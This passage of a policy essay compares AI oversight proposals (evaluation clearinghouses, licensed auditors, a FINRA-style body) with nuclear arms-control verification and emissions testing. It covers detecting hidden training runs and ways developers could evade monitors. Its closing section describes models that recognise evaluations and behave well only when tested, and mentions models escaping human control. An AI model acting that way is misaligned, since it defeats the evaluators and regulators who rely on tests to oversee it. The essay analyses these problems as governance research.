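One proposal would leave the testing to others and set up a public clearinghouse to collect and compare the results. The White House already has a similar program for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Fall's resignation, says that the program involves several federal bodies but does not name the testing center among them.

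An evaluation clearinghouse could run on a small budget, and it could reveal when two evaluators had reached different conclusions about the same model. But if filing were voluntary, a developer could commission five tests and submit only the two most favorable results. To prevent this, developers would have to register each test before it began and file every result, much as the Health Effects Institute requires its investigators to report analyses that found nothing. The clearinghouse would also need staff who could judge the quality of the tests.

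The Great American AI Act would instead have the center license private verification organizations. The center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Licensing could expand testing faster than hiring civil servants would, and the threat of losing a license would give auditors a reason to be careful.

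If developers chose their own auditors, they could favor the most lenient licensed firm, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities. The center could instead assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee on all developers. Company engineers might also speak less freely to the center if it could discipline their auditor.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally must join, and the industry funds FINRA through fees.

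A similar body for AI could pay salaries that the government can't match, and compulsory membership would solve the problem of access. It would probably have a mixed record of detecting wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, though much of it took place in a business outside their authority. The SEC also missed it.

The larger difficulty is that an AI industry body would have few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. Only five American developers are known to have testing agreements with the US center. If those five funded the body equally, each would provide a fifth of its income, and any rule strict enough to matter would affect one of its main funders. Congress could reduce this problem by fixing the fees in law and reserving most board seats for people from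 outside the industry.

An AI version of FINRA would also need an overseer like the SEC, with enough experts to notice when the industry had written lenient rules for itself. The SEC has several thousand staff, while the US testing center has $10 million a year and an acting director who also runs NIST.

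## Whether the precedents hold for AI

Proposals to regulate AI developers as FINRA regulates stockbrokers assume that the two industries are alike in the ways that matter. Researchers have debated such comparisons for about a decade, and they most often compare AI to nuclear technology.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works address four problems: how to govern a powerful new technology in its early years, how rival states can avoid a dangerous race, what international institutions could do, and how a government should regulate safety at home.

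Many of the lessons are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it for that reason. The study predicts that rivals will reject any AI agreement that tries to do the same. Another notes that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime project that built the first atomic bomb, and argues that AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep them far ahead. Studies of domestic regulation are more optimistic. Some propose requiring developers to show that their risks stay below preset limits, as operators of nuclear power plants must.

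Several works propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but most analyses of the idea stress how AI differs from nuclear technology. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close, because it can supply concepts, show what to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is true, but it justifies only modest uses of an analogy. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning as long as governments still dislike unequal deals, but a claim that inspectors could catch a cheating AI developer needs evidence about inspections. The number of works in the review is also weak evidence of how many experts accept the analogy, since Hatz included only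 works that draw on it.

### The argument for starting early

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines verification of three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, but some weaker systems failed badly. The IAEA at first checked mainly the sites that governments declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb using secret facilities, some of them next to sites that inspectors visited. After the discovery in 1991, the agency negotiated broader rights to look for hidden sites.

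Baker then considers rules on training large models, which takes thousands of specialized chips. He goes through the main objections that governments raised to nuclear inspections and asks whether AI inspections would face worse ones.

- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design.
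- **Cost.** By his rough calculations, inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022.
- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections, for instance, began with research reactors.

He concludes that AI verification could become as manageable as past arms control, but only if engineers first find affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they can extend later. The first condition assumes that much of the technical problem will be solved. The nuclear record also includes few known attempts at serious cheating, so it can't show how reliably even the best systems would catch one.

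*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international arrangements and also concluded that verification is essential. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons until defectors exposed the program. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying that treaty because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, a concern that AI developers share. But good inspections do not guarantee that an agreement will last. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

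*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed the available methods and found that most need years of research. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, but only if governments let them in. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board likewise considered computing power one of the most promising things to verify in a brief on the subject.

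Later proposals address parts of the verification problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how an operator could prove that a known group of chips did no undeclared work, but it does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research, including ways to find covert projects. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could verify shared commitments and warn that the methods vary in maturity.

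China and the United States have so far agreed on much less. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The technical work need not wait for a treaty, since the Geneva seismologists began theirs twenty years before there was one.

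### A one-kiloton test and a forbidden training run

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that an explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth whether or not the government responsible wants it to, while training a model produces no comparable signal. But training requires chips, which need electricity and cooling. Comparing a one-kiloton underground test with a training run that breaks a legal limit in an undeclared data center makes it clearer how much these requirements help with detection.

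A training run can last for weeks, so observers have more time to notice it than they have with a nuclear explosion. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock has a magnitude of about 4.05 to 4.45, depending on the region (National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012). The shaking is brief, but foreign stations record it. A data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellites can spot the center's large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters.

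The National Research Council estimated that distant stations could detect explosions of about 200 tons, and that stations within 1,600 kilometers could detect about 20 tons in places of interest to the United States. Satellites seem to find data centers reliably down to about 10 megawatts, but that threshold comes from a single analysis, in which software recognized every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

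Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the legal limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

| Hidden chips | Power (megawatts) | Cooling | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
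|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Very large plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like a hospital's | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

Anyone secretly exceeding the highest limit would need a site that is very hard to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest limit, which a site too small for satellites to recognize could exceed in a month.

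Nuclear test monitors face a background of about 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4, or more than 7,000 a year, but they can dismiss most of them by location or depth, as *Progress in CTBT Monitoring* notes. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, but monitors could plausibly check every site of this size. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, along with millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

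Monitoring AI training differs from monitoring nuclear tests because a lawful data center can begin a forbidden training run with the chips it already has, while an earthquake cannot become a nuclear test. Monitors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They could check the operator's logs, repeat a sample of the work on trusted machines, or limit the traffic between groups of chips, since large training runs depend on fast communication. The *Summary* from MIRI, an institute that campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, warns that indirect signs such as power use are hard to rely on when the operator is trying to deceive monitors.

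**False alarms.** In the regions that most interested American monitors, the National Research Council counted fewer than about one problem event a year, few enough for inspectors to visit every site. Koopmanschap and Barten give no comparable rate for data centers. If a method wrongly flagged 1 percent of 20,000 small data centers, inspectors would have to visit 200 innocent owners, many with commercial secrets to protect.

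The National Research Council thought only two ways of hiding a nuclear test, apart from testing below the detection threshold, deserved serious discussion: disguising it as a mining blast and muffling it in a cavity. In 1976 the Soviet Union partly muffled an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity about 74 meters across, but it had made that cavity five years earlier with a 64-kiloton explosion, which was far too large to hide.

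An AI developer has easier options, such as dividing a run among several small sites or mixing it with lawful work in a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its operator is actively hiding it. Ten thousand chips would be 0.05 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

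For this reason Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could watch new supplies closely. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium more than seismology, and it shares the weakness Iraq exploited, which is that it can't find material that never entered the accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that remote sensing would miss some dangerous violations, and proposes adding protected channels for whistleblowers.

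The physical evidence therefore partly answers the objection for large sites and new chips, but not for small hidden sites that use chips already in circulation.

### A target that keeps moving

Supporters of early preparation can cite seismology, which was also immature in 1958, when the Geneva experts had data from only one underground nuclear test. Decades of government-funded research lowered the detection threshold from kilotons to a few hundred tons. This is good evidence that such funding can turn a poor measuring system into a strong one.

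A kiloton is the same amount of energy now as it was in 1958, so each explosion of known size permanently improved the seismologists' calibration. But the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms improve, so a limit that is strict enough this year may be too loose next year. Lowering the limit brings in smaller sites that are harder to find, so an AI developer may find it easier to cheat as time passes.

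Tests of the models themselves have a similar problem. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It suggests that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress. But governments would have to sign that agreement before the tests were ready, and nothing in the nuclear record resolves this objection.

### Experts and data inside the companies

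Governments built the first nuclear weapons and employed many of the people who understood them, whereas private companies lead AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that companies may give too little weight to national interests in their race to get ahead.

Regulators have had to rely on companies' own measurements before, and the EPA found a way to make power companies' chimney monitors trustworthy. The university team that exposed Volkswagen's emissions had a tiny fraction of the company's staff and budget, but it could get hold of the cars, whereas an unreleased AI model stays on its developer's servers.

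Legislators can address the part of the objection about access by requiring it in law, as the EU's AI Act does. Governments can attract some of the missing specialists with money, but they may not be able to recruit a large pool of experts who have no ties to the developers, even if they pay well.

### No unit for danger

Fujimoto and Benz attribute the success of nuclear verification to physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. For example, a treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can distinguish a dangerous AI model from a safe one. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

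This objection somewhat overstates what seismologists achieved. They measured yield, not danger, and governments set the limit at 150 kilotons. Governments could also set a limit on computing power or on a model's score in a hacking test. Validation is the harder problem, because engineers could check a seismic estimate with a cable beside the bomb, but AI evaluators often have no independent measurement to check a test score against.

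The polygraph, or lie detector, shows how far a measurement can spread without such a check. It records real changes in the body, such as shifts in blood pressure, but scientists found only limited evidence that these changes reveal lies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that courts largely rejected it, yet by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring.

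When the danger is specific, AI evaluators can compare a hacking score with a model's success against realistic computer systems, or measure how much the model helps a novice. For a broader danger, such as a model escaping human control, they have no agreed scale and very few real cases with which to calibrate one.

### Models that notice the test

After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, regulators began testing cars in less predictable ways. AI evaluators can do the same by varying their tests and making them look more like ordinary work. They can also examine records of how people use a model.

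Road testing worked well for cars because the Volkswagens polluted heavily on almost every trip, so a few drives around California were enough to reveal the problem. A model, however, might behave well in millions of conversations and do serious harm only in a rare situation that nobody thought to test. Volkswagen's software also relied on a few signals to detect a test, and regulators could identify and change them. A capable model can use anything in its input to detect one, including how convenient an opportunity to misbehave appears.

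Nuclear monitors faced governments that tried to hide explosions, but the explosions themselves could not respond to being watched. The emissions record suggests that realistic, unpredictable tests would catch some deceptive models, but it gives no reason to expect them to catch a model that was good at recognizing tests and rarely had a chance to cause harm.
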